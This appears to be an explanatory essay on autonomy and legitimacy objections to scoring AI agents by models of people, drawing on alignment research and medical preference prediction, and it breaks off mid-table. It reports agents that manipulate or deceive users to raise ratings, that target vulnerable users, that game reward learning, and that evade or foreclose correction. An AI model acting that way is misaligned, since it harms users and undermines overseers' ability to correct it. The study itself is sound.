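# Autonomy and legitimacy objections to judging people's outcomes by models of them

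## Replacing a person's verdict with a model of the person

Developers often train AI agents, programs that choose their own actions, to win people's approval, and an agent can win approval by changing the people who give it. One remedy proposed in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want, is to score the agent by the verdict of someone it cannot influence. This could be the same person as they were earlier, as they would have been without the agent, or as a predictive model represents them. Any such stand-in for the actual person is a modelled judge. Critics object on grounds of autonomy that a modelled judge overrides what the actual person now thinks, and on grounds of legitimacy that the people who install it may have no right to do so.

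Autonomy here means a person's authority over their own life and values, which is different from having their preferences satisfied. A butler who guesses every wish correctly but never lets his employer choose satisfies the employer's preferences without respecting his autonomy. "Legitimate" can describe a scheme whose operators have the right to let it judge for someone, or a change in someone's values that came about in an acceptable way, such as through teaching rather than deceit. These are separate questions, since a company with no right to judge its customers might still be correct that somebody had manipulated them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences should have "authority and legitimacy" once an AI system can alter them.

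### How approval becomes a reason to change people

The usual method for training an agent is reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the agent finds the world in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A reward function $R$ turns that step into a number. Over $H$ steps the agent's total score is

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

and training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the total it can expect. For a game, the programmer can write $R$ down. Nobody knows how to write it down for an assistant that helps people run their lives, so developers use ratings, clicks or thumbs-up instead, or train a second model to predict them.

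A person's ratings cause trouble because the person is part of the world that the agent acts on. Mara, an invented user who is the running example here, asks an assistant to teach her opera, and it does. Over the same months it also shifts her taste in news, which she never asked for. Before the assistant began, she rated pop 6, opera 2, neutral news 7 and partisan news 1. Afterwards she rates pop 5, opera 8, neutral news 3 and partisan news 9. Each kind of evening combines one type of music with one type of news, and its total is the sum of those two ratings.

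| Evening | By Mara's earlier ratings | By Mara's later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pop with neutral news | 6 + 7 = 13 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Opera with neutral news | 2 + 7 = 9 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Pop with partisan news | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Opera with partisan news | 2 + 1 = 3 | 8 + 9 = 17 |

Pop with neutral news ranks first, at 13, by her values as recorded before the agent began to act. After living with the assistant and its effects, she ranks opera with partisan news first, at 17. The two columns put the four evenings in exactly opposite order.

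Suppose the developers score the assistant by whatever Mara says at the time. It can get at most 13 an evening if it leaves her as she was, but 17 if it changes her. The scoring rule therefore contains an influence incentive, a feature that lets an agent score higher by changing the person whose verdict counts. Two of the four extra points come from the opera lessons she wanted, which raise the music score from 6 to 8, and two come from the political drift she did not want, which raises the news score from 7 to 9, so the rule rewards both changes equally.

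Changing Mara also lowers the assistant's score at first. Suppose it takes ten evenings of opera and partisan news, which she still rates by her earlier values. The assistant loses 10 points on each of those evenings, 100 in all, and then needs another 25 evenings to earn them back at 4 points an evening. Changing her therefore improves the total score for an assistant that plans a year ahead, but not for one that plans only a month ahead.

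Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a person can hold one of two sets of values and cannot return to the old set. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an agent scored by ratings as they come in will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. In their example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first showing, so the recommender loses 100 points, but it also makes him a believer, who awards 100 points for every later showing. Over three steps or more, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. Shortening the agent's planning horizon does not always solve the problem. Clickbait pleases people at once and erodes their trust later, so agents that look only one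 step ahead are the most likely to show it.

An agent could use crude means to change what its user asks for. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy every comfort in the afterlife. They also describe a case that may already be real, in which a social network wears down a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes what the site serves.

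Experiments with language models support this worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble everyday use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Replacing a person with a simulation therefore does not by itself remove the incentive to manipulate, because an agent can manipulate a simulated user who takes part in the conversation much as it can a real one.

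### Whose values go into the sum

Carroll and colleagues replace the reward function $R$ with $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's values or, more strictly, their whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods that affect how they rate things. The agent's action at one step helps determine both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$. The same evening can then earn different rewards depending on which $\theta$ is used to rate it, so choosing a judge means choosing $\theta$.

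| Scoring rule | Values used at step $t$ | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ |
| Final | Those the person holds at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ |
| Initial | Those the person held at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ |
| Do-nothing | Those the person would be expected to hold had the agent done nothing | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ |

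Under both real-time and final scoring, the actual person gives the verdict. Final scoring gives the agent more freedom, because the person's earlier complaints don't count toward the total. In Mara's case, the ten evenings that lost the assistant 100 points under real-time scoring would each earn it 17 once the changed Mara looked back on them. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, to be close to final scoring.

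Initial scoring judges outcomes by the person's earlier values, $\theta_0$, but it still requires a model. Mara once rated opera 2, but she never rated the particular recital the assistant is considering, so developers must fit a reward model to her old ratings and use it to predict how she would have rated the recital. Scoring by $\theta_0$ also risks value lock-in, in which an agent keeps serving a person's old values, or restores them, even though the person has changed or would have changed.

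The do-nothing rule judges outcomes by a counterfactual self, the person as they would have become if the agent had done nothing or followed a fixed safe policy. In the formula, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and the inner sum weights each possible set of values by the probability that the person would have come to hold it. If Mara had an even chance of coming to love opera anyway, perhaps through a friend, the rule would rate an opera evening 5, halfway between 2 and 8.

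A simulated self is a predictive model, such as a language model fitted to a person's data, that outputs the verdict the person is expected to give. It has no row in the table because its $\theta$ depends on which data it is fitted to. A model fitted once, to what Mara wrote and rated before she began using the assistant, approximates $\theta_0$. If developers refit the model every week, it approximates $\theta_t$, and the influence incentive returns because the assistant now affects the data.

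Whether scoring by a fixed $\theta$ removes the agent's reason to change people depends on the definition of an incentive. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the agent can raise its score by changing the feedback that trains its reward function, and with a fixed $\theta$ it cannot. Carroll and colleagues use a broader test, under which a rule creates an incentive if every policy that scores best under it alters the course the person's values would have taken had the agent done nothing. A fixed $\theta$ can create an incentive in this sense. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant scored by his initial values should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he is there. His change of heart does not itself raise the agent's score, but the agent cannot get the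 best score without causing it.

### Counterfactual reward modelling

The do-nothing formula does not explain how an agent could find out what someone would have valued. Everitt and Hutter give a procedure for a similar rule, which they call counterfactual reward modelling. It needs a causal model of the world, a record of past states and feedback, an ordinary reward model that turns feedback into a reward function, and a policy known to be safe. The safe policy might come from training an agent in a sealed simulation to a modest, below-human level of competence. The agent then goes through these steps for each policy it might follow.

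1. It predicts what would happen under the candidate policy, including the feedback the person would give.
2. From the predicted and past events together it infers what the person most probably values, allowing for feedback that its own conduct would have distorted.
3. It works out what feedback a person with those values would have given had the agent followed the safe policy from the start.
4. It passes this hypothetical feedback to the reward model, which takes it at face value and returns a reward function $\tilde\Theta$.
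5. It adds up $R(S_k;\tilde\Theta)$ over the states $S_k$ that the candidate policy would bring about.

The agent adopts the policy with the highest total, takes one action, and repeats the process. The states in step 5 are the ones the candidate policy actually leads to, but the values used to rate them come from a history that never happened. The agent therefore cannot raise its score by flattering or frightening the actual person.

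Everitt and Hutter illustrate the procedure with a small grid on which an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The agent does not know whether the user likes or dislikes each kind of object. An expert in one corner reports the user's tastes correctly, while a fool in another corner approves of everything. An ordinary agent will usually do better by visiting the fool and then delivering every object it can find. The safe policy moves only within the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. A counterfactual agent therefore rates its deliveries by what the expert would have told it, even if it has spoken to the fool.

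Under this scheme, what the person actually says counts only as evidence about what they would have said. The assistant would use Mara's praise for partisan news to estimate what she would have said if she had met only the safe policy, and the praise would have no further authority. The result therefore depends heavily on the safe policy, and whoever selects it decides in advance which of Mara's changes will count. If the policy does nothing, the counterfactual Mara probably doesn't appreciate opera. If it teaches music and leaves the news alone, she may love opera and still prefer neutral news.

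### Learning that the agent cannot steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe the general property that such designs aim for. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns that answer by asking and can do nothing to change it. Suppose instead that the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child can then choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants a high score asks the mother. This is true even if asking her takes a point off the score, because 10 minus 1 is still more than 1. Yet the child could have become a banker without asking and kept the point, so asking gained nothing. Armstrong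 and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable when the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover and cannot change. Write $h$ for the full history of what the agent did and saw, and $\mu$ for a possible world. The process is uninfluenceable if its verdicts have the form

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

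The agent's conduct enters the calculation only through $P(\mu\mid h)$, its belief about which world it is in. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can plan to learn more, but not to end up believing one thing rather than another.

A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that no policy shift the expected result. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. The child then can't change the expected result by choosing which parent to ask. Even so, if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, no fact fixes the right career until the child picks a parent. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that this loophole matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its task is to win. Before the toss, it may swap its goal so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. The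 odds of being rewarded for a white win stay at one half, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

They also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a note in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only try to find out what that goal is. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note, because the person's counterfactual self is now the judge.

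In a simulated version of the career problem, agents moved around a grid and lost 0.1 points per step, so taking the time to ask a parent lowered their score. The counterfactual agent treated whatever the mother would say as correct. When both parents would have said doctor, an ordinary agent learned to avoid asking them. Without their answers, it could keep counting banking as half right, so it went for the money and gave itself 4.9 points, although its true score was −0.1. The counterfactual agent went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 2.45 points, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

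That last comparison calls for some caution, because the experimenters measured both agents by the mother's answer, which was the counterfactual agent's own standard. If the father had been right, the ordinary agent would have looked better. The case where both parents say doctor is stronger evidence, because the ordinary agent fails there by anyone's standard.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal beforehand. The autonomy objection arises from this technical constraint. If Mara can change the standard by changing her mind, the assistant could change the standard by influencing her.

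### Influence without an incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats most of these proposals as instances of a path-specific objective, which counts only some of the causal paths by which an action affects the score. The assistant's choice of news affects Mara's rating directly, because she likes or dislikes the article, and indirectly, because the article changes her tastes and therefore how she rates it. The objective counts the direct effect and leaves out the effect through her tastes. To compute it, designers score each action as if Mara had, in place of her actual tastes, baseline tastes that the agent's choice does not affect.

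Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part of the world delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by steering it. They offer designers three baselines. Designers can freeze the delicate part at its starting value, which corresponds to the earlier self, or calculate how it would have developed under a trusted policy, which corresponds to the counterfactual self. Failing that, they can assume a simple rule for how it tends to drift.

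In a toy case, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing in the way on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent shoves him in and collects 10 points. An agent scored as if the man were still on the path gains nothing by shoving him, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path instead.

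The same adaptability explains why the method does not prevent influence. It removes the agent's motive to influence people but does not penalize the influence itself. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article, assuming that readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Ordinary training pushed readers towards more predictable tastes. All three baselines slowed this drift with no real loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed people's preferences somewhat. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to affect it won't harm it. Farquhar and colleagues regard stability as hard to prove. Mara's political views may not be stable, so her assistant could change them without any incentive to do so if the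 liveliest opera criticism happens to appear in partisan papers.

Experiments alone cannot establish these path-specific effects beyond a single step. Designers need extra assumptions, which they can guarantee in a simulation they have built but not about a living person. No trial on Mara could show what score the assistant would have earned from her untouched tastes over a year, so the designers have to rely on their model of her for that number.

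### Simulated people in training

Researchers have studied counterfactual judges mostly in theory and in toy environments, but developers already use simulated people to train language models, mainly because using real people is slow and expensive.

The simplest way to model a user is to instruct a chatbot to play one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that this works poorly because chatbots are too cooperative and tidy, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. The researchers therefore trained a model on the human side of about 340,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far, it predicts the user's next message or that the user will leave. Its opening messages were about as varied as real people's. When it played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, the success rate of the assistant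 GPT-4o fell from 74.6% to 57.4%, which suggests how much the politer simulations had inflated that rate.

Realism matters more once an assistant learns from the simulation, because the assistant can score much higher with a simulated user without becoming any better for real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, while two other language models marked each conversation from 0 to 10. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of the resulting assistants. The copy trained with a role-playing chatbot raised its score with that chatbot from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator fitted to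 human messages 58% of the time.

In that experiment the simulated user only talked, and separate models did the scoring. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had the simulator do both. Before each reply, it writes a private reaction to the assistant's last answer and a rating from 1 to 5, and the average rating is the assistant's training reward. A small assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements on a test built from real users' requests, up from 28.8%. Training with an external scorer produced about the same result (41.1%) but took more than twice as much computation.

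The simulator is fully a modelled judge, but it is less closely connected to actual people than its first-person format suggests. It learned from ratings produced by another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the conversations and inferred what the users thought. On a separate set of 909 conversations that people did rate, the simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.4. The simulated user also reads everything the assistant writes before rating it, so the lesson of Williams and Carroll's experiment applies here too.

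*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead delays the verdict to try to keep the agent from influencing it. A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen, which the assistant has just shaped. A customer who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution will rate the shop assistant well until the television arrives. Under the *RLHS* method, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy, a separate world model generates the outcome, and a judge compares the service only after that. Because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant claimed, overselling no longer improves the rating. In the main experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the judge.

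Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants shopped for products with hidden features, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their needs, and rated again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
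| True utility of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants were indistinguishable on first impressions but differed widely once people had seen the results. This evidence comes from people choosing for themselves, and it is the best case so far for letting a simulated verdict replace an immediate one. However, Liang and colleagues hold the customer's preferences fixed throughout, so their method corrects only for false beliefs about what the customer will get. It cannot detect an assistant that changed what the customer wants. Mara has no false belief about partisan news for the method to correct. She has read plenty of it and, with full hindsight, rates it 9.

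To judge in Mara's place, a simulator would also have to model Mara specifically. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) criticizes earlier purpose-trained simulators for modelling generic users rather than specific individuals, and its own method rewards a model for being indistinguishable from the real user. In *PRISM-X* (2026), each simulated user stands in for one participant. The experimenters gave GPT-4o a person's demographics, their written instructions to a chatbot and their own account of their values, then asked it to rank four assistants in that person's place.

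The experimenters ran the simulation in two ways, and the difference bears on whether an agent can influence such a judge. In one, the simulated participant ranked the assistants after reading transcripts of the real participant's conversations. In the other, it talked with all four assistants itself and then ranked them. In the second version, a simulated Mara would have taken the opera lessons herself, and she might have picked up the taste for partisan news too before giving her verdict.

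## Does the model override the person's own judgment?

Suppose the developers score the assistant using a model of Mara's earlier self. A year later, Mara rates an evening of opera and partisan news 17, but the model gives it 3, and the assistant's score depends on the model's rating. Critics who appeal to autonomy think this wrongs her.

1. A competent adult's judgment about her own life has authority. Other people should act on it because it is hers, and not only because she probably knows what is good for her.
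2. Where Mara's judgment differs from the modelled judge's, the scheme gives hers no weight.
3. The scheme therefore overrides her judgment.

### Authority and evidence

In medicine, a doctor's judgment about what is good for a patient is evidence for her to weigh, but she has the authority to decide. A surgeon who thinks a patient is wrong to refuse an operation can argue with her but cannot operate without her consent, even if he is right about what would be good for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), an article about using predictive models in children's medicine, gives the usual principle that clinicians should respect the autonomy of adults who have the capacity to make the decision in question, and be guided by their wishes.

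A rating less clearly has this kind of authority. Mara makes a decision about her own life when she tells the assistant to stop sending her political news, but when she gives last night's recital an 8, she reports how much she liked it, and a developer who discounts that report has not disobeyed her. The distinction is less clear in practice, because if Mara knows that her ratings steer the assistant, giving partisan news a 9 is one way for her to ask for more of it.

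The first premise also assumes that the judgment is really hers, which people will dispute if they think the assistant manufactured her approval. That doubt applies to the partisan news but not to the opera, which she came to love through lessons she had asked for. A judge fixed at her earlier values discounts her new ratings of both.

The second premise is accurate for a judge of that kind, because nothing Mara says now can change what she valued then. But a judge modelled on her counterfactual self makes some use of what she says now. Before the lessons, the assistant put the probability that she would come to love opera without its help at 50%, so it rated an opera evening 5. Suppose the lessons win over everyone who would have come to love opera anyway, and 80% of those who would not. When Mara now gives opera an 8, the probability that she would have loved it anyway rises to about 56%,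 and the assistant's rating rises to about 5.3. If the lessons won over everybody, her 8 would be no evidence of whether she would have loved opera anyway, and the rating would stay at 5.

The assistant cannot learn the figure of 80% just by watching her. As Everitt and Hutter point out, an agent never observes a person's true values, so it cannot learn from its data how those values produce feedback in different circumstances. The designers have to specify that relationship. If they get it wrong, even an agent that reasons flawlessly can become confident of the wrong values. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent whose designers gave the fool and the expert equal credibility might consult both and average their answers.

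So the second premise has to be amended. Some schemes do give Mara's judgment weight, but only as evidence, and the designers choose how much to discount it. The amended premise still supports the charge because, according to the first premise, her judgment counts as more than evidence.

### Training score, instruction and final say

Whether this overrides Mara's judgment depends on what the model has replaced. A person's judgment can supply the score that developers use to train an agent, the instructions the agent follows in use (such as Mara's request for a quiet evening without politics), and the decision to keep the agent running or to stop, correct or retrain it. A defender of modelled judges can reply that they replace only the training score, much as an examiner licenses a taxi driver but the passenger still chooses the destination and can get out.

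The reply is partly right. Assigning a score during training does not by itself affect Mara, and she has no obvious right to have developers train their software on her opinions. But training also determines how the assistant responds to instructions. Suppose Mara asks for opera and partisan news. Based on her earlier ratings, the assistant gets 3 points for obeying her and 13 for providing pop and neutral news instead, so the highest-scoring policy is to ignore her request.

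Developers could add a reward for obedience. It would have to exceed 10 points to change the assistant's choice, so suppose they set it at 11. The assistant would then earn 14 points for obeying her and 13 for ignoring her. But it would earn 24 if it could get her to ask for pop with neutral news. The developers installed the modelled judge to remove an incentive to influence her, but the reward for obedience creates a new one, which favours her old tastes.

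They could instead score the assistant only on how well it carries out each request, compared with other ways of carrying it out. Mara chooses opera for tonight, and the judge's ratings determine which recording counts as a good choice. This version fits the reply well, but it gives up much of the protection the judge was meant to provide. Once Mara asks for partisan news, the ratings no longer affect whether she gets it, however she came to want it.

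Ensuring that the person has the final say is harder. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two levels of corrigibility, or openness to correction. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop its user from changing its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to change it, and to avoid making hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

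One of Everitt and Hutter's designs evaluates plans by the reward function the agent has inferred so far, and plans as if later feedback would change nothing. The agent therefore has no incentive to manipulate feedback, but it also has no incentive to keep receiving it. They imagine an agent of this type that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may correctly predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will then try to change its objective. It starts the process anyway because its current objective rewards diamonds, and by the time the user objects, neither of them can stop it. They warn that, in the worst case, such agents could accidentally remove the user's ability to give more feedback.

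An assistant scored against Mara's earlier values could do the same on a small scale. In January it could spend her whole entertainment budget on non-refundable tickets to a year of pop concerts, even though it predicts that she will prefer opera by March. She would still have the right to correct it, but the money would already be spent.

An agent that does account for the effect of later feedback can behave worse. In a variant of the grid, the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their opinions. An agent that plans by its current objective, and foresees that new feedback would change how it acts, runs from both. If the fool catches it, it adopts the fool's standard and then runs only from the expert. Everitt and Hutter add that much the same analysis applies to an agent that works from a memory of its initial reward function, and an earlier-self judge is a memory of that kind.

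Their other designs do better on this point. An agent that is unsure what its user values, and treats feedback as evidence of those values, has an incentive to keep the user able to give feedback. It also has a reason to delay commitments that new information might show to be mistakes. Counterfactual reward modelling has the same advantages, so the warning does not apply equally to every modelled judge.

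These advantages depend on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to values, and without a way for people to correct those assumptions, the agent may fail to be even weakly corrigible. The assistant's incentive is also only to keep Mara's feedback informative, not to do what she says. In the case where the lessons win over everybody, her praise for opera gives the assistant no information, so it has no incentive to preserve her ability to give it.

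The reply therefore succeeds if safeguards independent of the modelled judge protect Mara's instructions and her power to stop the agent. It fails if the training score also determines how the agent treats her instructions and her attempts to correct it. Even if the developers changed only the training signal, the effects can extend well beyond it.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The fullest debate about letting a model stand in for a person's judgment concerns hospital patients. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when a key decision about their treatment is needed. In many countries a surrogate, often a close relative, must then decide as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient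 would have chosen, which is the only part a predictor can help with, from the moral claim that others should act on the answer.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. It would use demographic facts such as age and sex, together with a large survey of people's treatment preferences. Critics objected that statistics about other people were the wrong basis for a decision about this patient. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model further trained on material such as the patient's own emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires.

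The opening case is S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops and who is in a persistent vegetative state six months later. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. The predictor would estimate what she would have wanted and how strongly. It would also estimate how she would have wanted others to reach the decision, including how much say to give her family.

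Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that a tool that predicts patients' preferences could respect their autonomy, because giving patients the treatment they would have wanted is different from respecting their autonomy. Suppose a doctor secretly gives a competent patient a placebo, reasonably assuming that the patient would prefer it. If matching someone's preferences were enough to respect his autonomy, the doctor would have respected it, and that seems plainly wrong. Annoni thinks the better reasons for building predictors are that they could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve relatives of some of the burden, so he does not conclude that hospitals should reject them.

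In their reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) agree that respect for autonomy is more than satisfying preferences, but deny that their proposal has anything to do with the placebo case. They say a competent patient's current choices have "clear priority", and deception undermines those choices however well the treatment suits the patient's values. When a patient can no longer choose, others should look first to any instructions she left, and only then to her general values. They add that if respect always required the person's explicit consent at the time, it would rule out advance directives, emergency treatment of unconscious patients and even routine repeat prescriptions.

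For patients like S, this reply seems right. Somebody has to decide, and a decision based on her own values respects her more than one based only on other people's view of her best interests. But the reply relies on present choice coming first, which is the point that critics of modelled judges make about Mara. Unlike S, Mara can speak, and she may be telling the assistant every evening what she wants. Earp and colleagues rank a model of a person's values last, after the person's present choice and any instructions they have left. They explicitly do not propose to override people who can still decide for themselves.

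Some users under an agent's influence may resemble patients who have lost capacity, as a defender of modelled judges might argue. But someone else decides for a patient only after doctors establish that she lacks capacity. A scoring rule applies to every user from the first day without any such assessment, including users whose judgment nobody has reason to doubt.

### Understanding, deference and deeper values

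Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, raise objections that would apply even to patients who cannot speak. The title refers to the description of language models as parrots that reproduce patterns in text without grasping its meaning. They worry that a predictor could fall back on the most common view in its general training data but express it in the patient's favourite phrases, making other people's opinion sound like hers.

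They argue that an accurate predictor would not be enough either, because its answers could be correct by chance. Respecting someone's autonomy, they say, means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes experience of her as a person. They think only another autonomous agent can fully give this respect.

Earp and colleagues answer these and other critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). A family may know that a grandfather wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. Even if they don't know exactly why he wants this, knowing it helps them respect his wishes. A predictor could also offer reasons for people to examine. It might point to an old email in which a patient, saddened that a friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want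 to be kept alive like that.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, such as an email, relatives and doctors do better to read it directly, because training a model further on the records strips away who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and still produces a confident answer. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would present the patient's own statements word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives and clinicians would then weigh the statements together.

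The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since many small clues might together support a prediction that no single statement supports. The proposal is still useful for people who can speak. An assistant could show Mara what she wrote about partisan news two years ago and let her decide whether she still agrees with it.

Starke and Jox also doubt that people would keep control in practice. Once people regard a predictor as more accurate than relatives, they argue, relatives will not feel able to disregard it, and hospitals may not let them: "De facto, the P4 [the personalised predictor] will decide, not the surrogate." In 2026 Earp and colleagues replied that use should be optional and that hospital policies should leave people responsible for the decision. A reviewer of their article objected that even an optional tool might make relatives feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues accept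 that this could happen, and recommend starting with small, controlled studies that measure how much pressure people feel to defer.

That concession matters to whether a person has the final say. Mara might keep every formal power to correct her assistant and still hesitate to overrule a model presented to her as her true self.

The 2026 reply also clarifies the predictor's target. It agrees with another critic, Schwan, that the tool should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would actually have chosen something else. If a morbid fear of needles once kept a patient from consenting to medication through a drip, doctors should not withhold it now for that reason. This is humane when she is unconscious, but using the same target for people who can speak would be risky. If she were awake and refusing the drip, the model would give doctors a reason to discount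 her refusal. The target is also harder to test, because researchers can compare a model's output with people's choices but cannot observe their deeper values.

### How accurate are surrogates and digital twins?

The case for predictors in medicine depends heavily on how often relatives are wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' answers about hypothetical medical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. The studies covered 151 scenarios and included 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) found similar accuracy in a Swiss sample of 667 people over 50, who scored an average of 1.9 out of 3 when tested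 on their partners' end-of-life preferences for specific treatments.

Starke had criticised the personalised predictor but later helped build something close to one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. However, even the best result was wrong for nearly three people in ten, and the study covered only one medical question.

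Studies of predictions about the rest of life report higher accuracy, but their headline figures are adjusted. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models, which then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, in each person's place. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. As Earp and colleagues explain, this does not mean that 85% of the answers matched. In another study, with more than 2,000 people, the same adjustment raised average accuracy from 72% to 88%. The 85% is not comparable with the 68% for human surrogates, which has no such adjustment, although Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of about 85% would far exceed that of most surrogates.

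In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built digital twins, or simulated versions of people, by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic choices and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm. The studies measured 164 outcomes and had 1,784 participants, and each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

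Accuracy in the table is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
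| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin, with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

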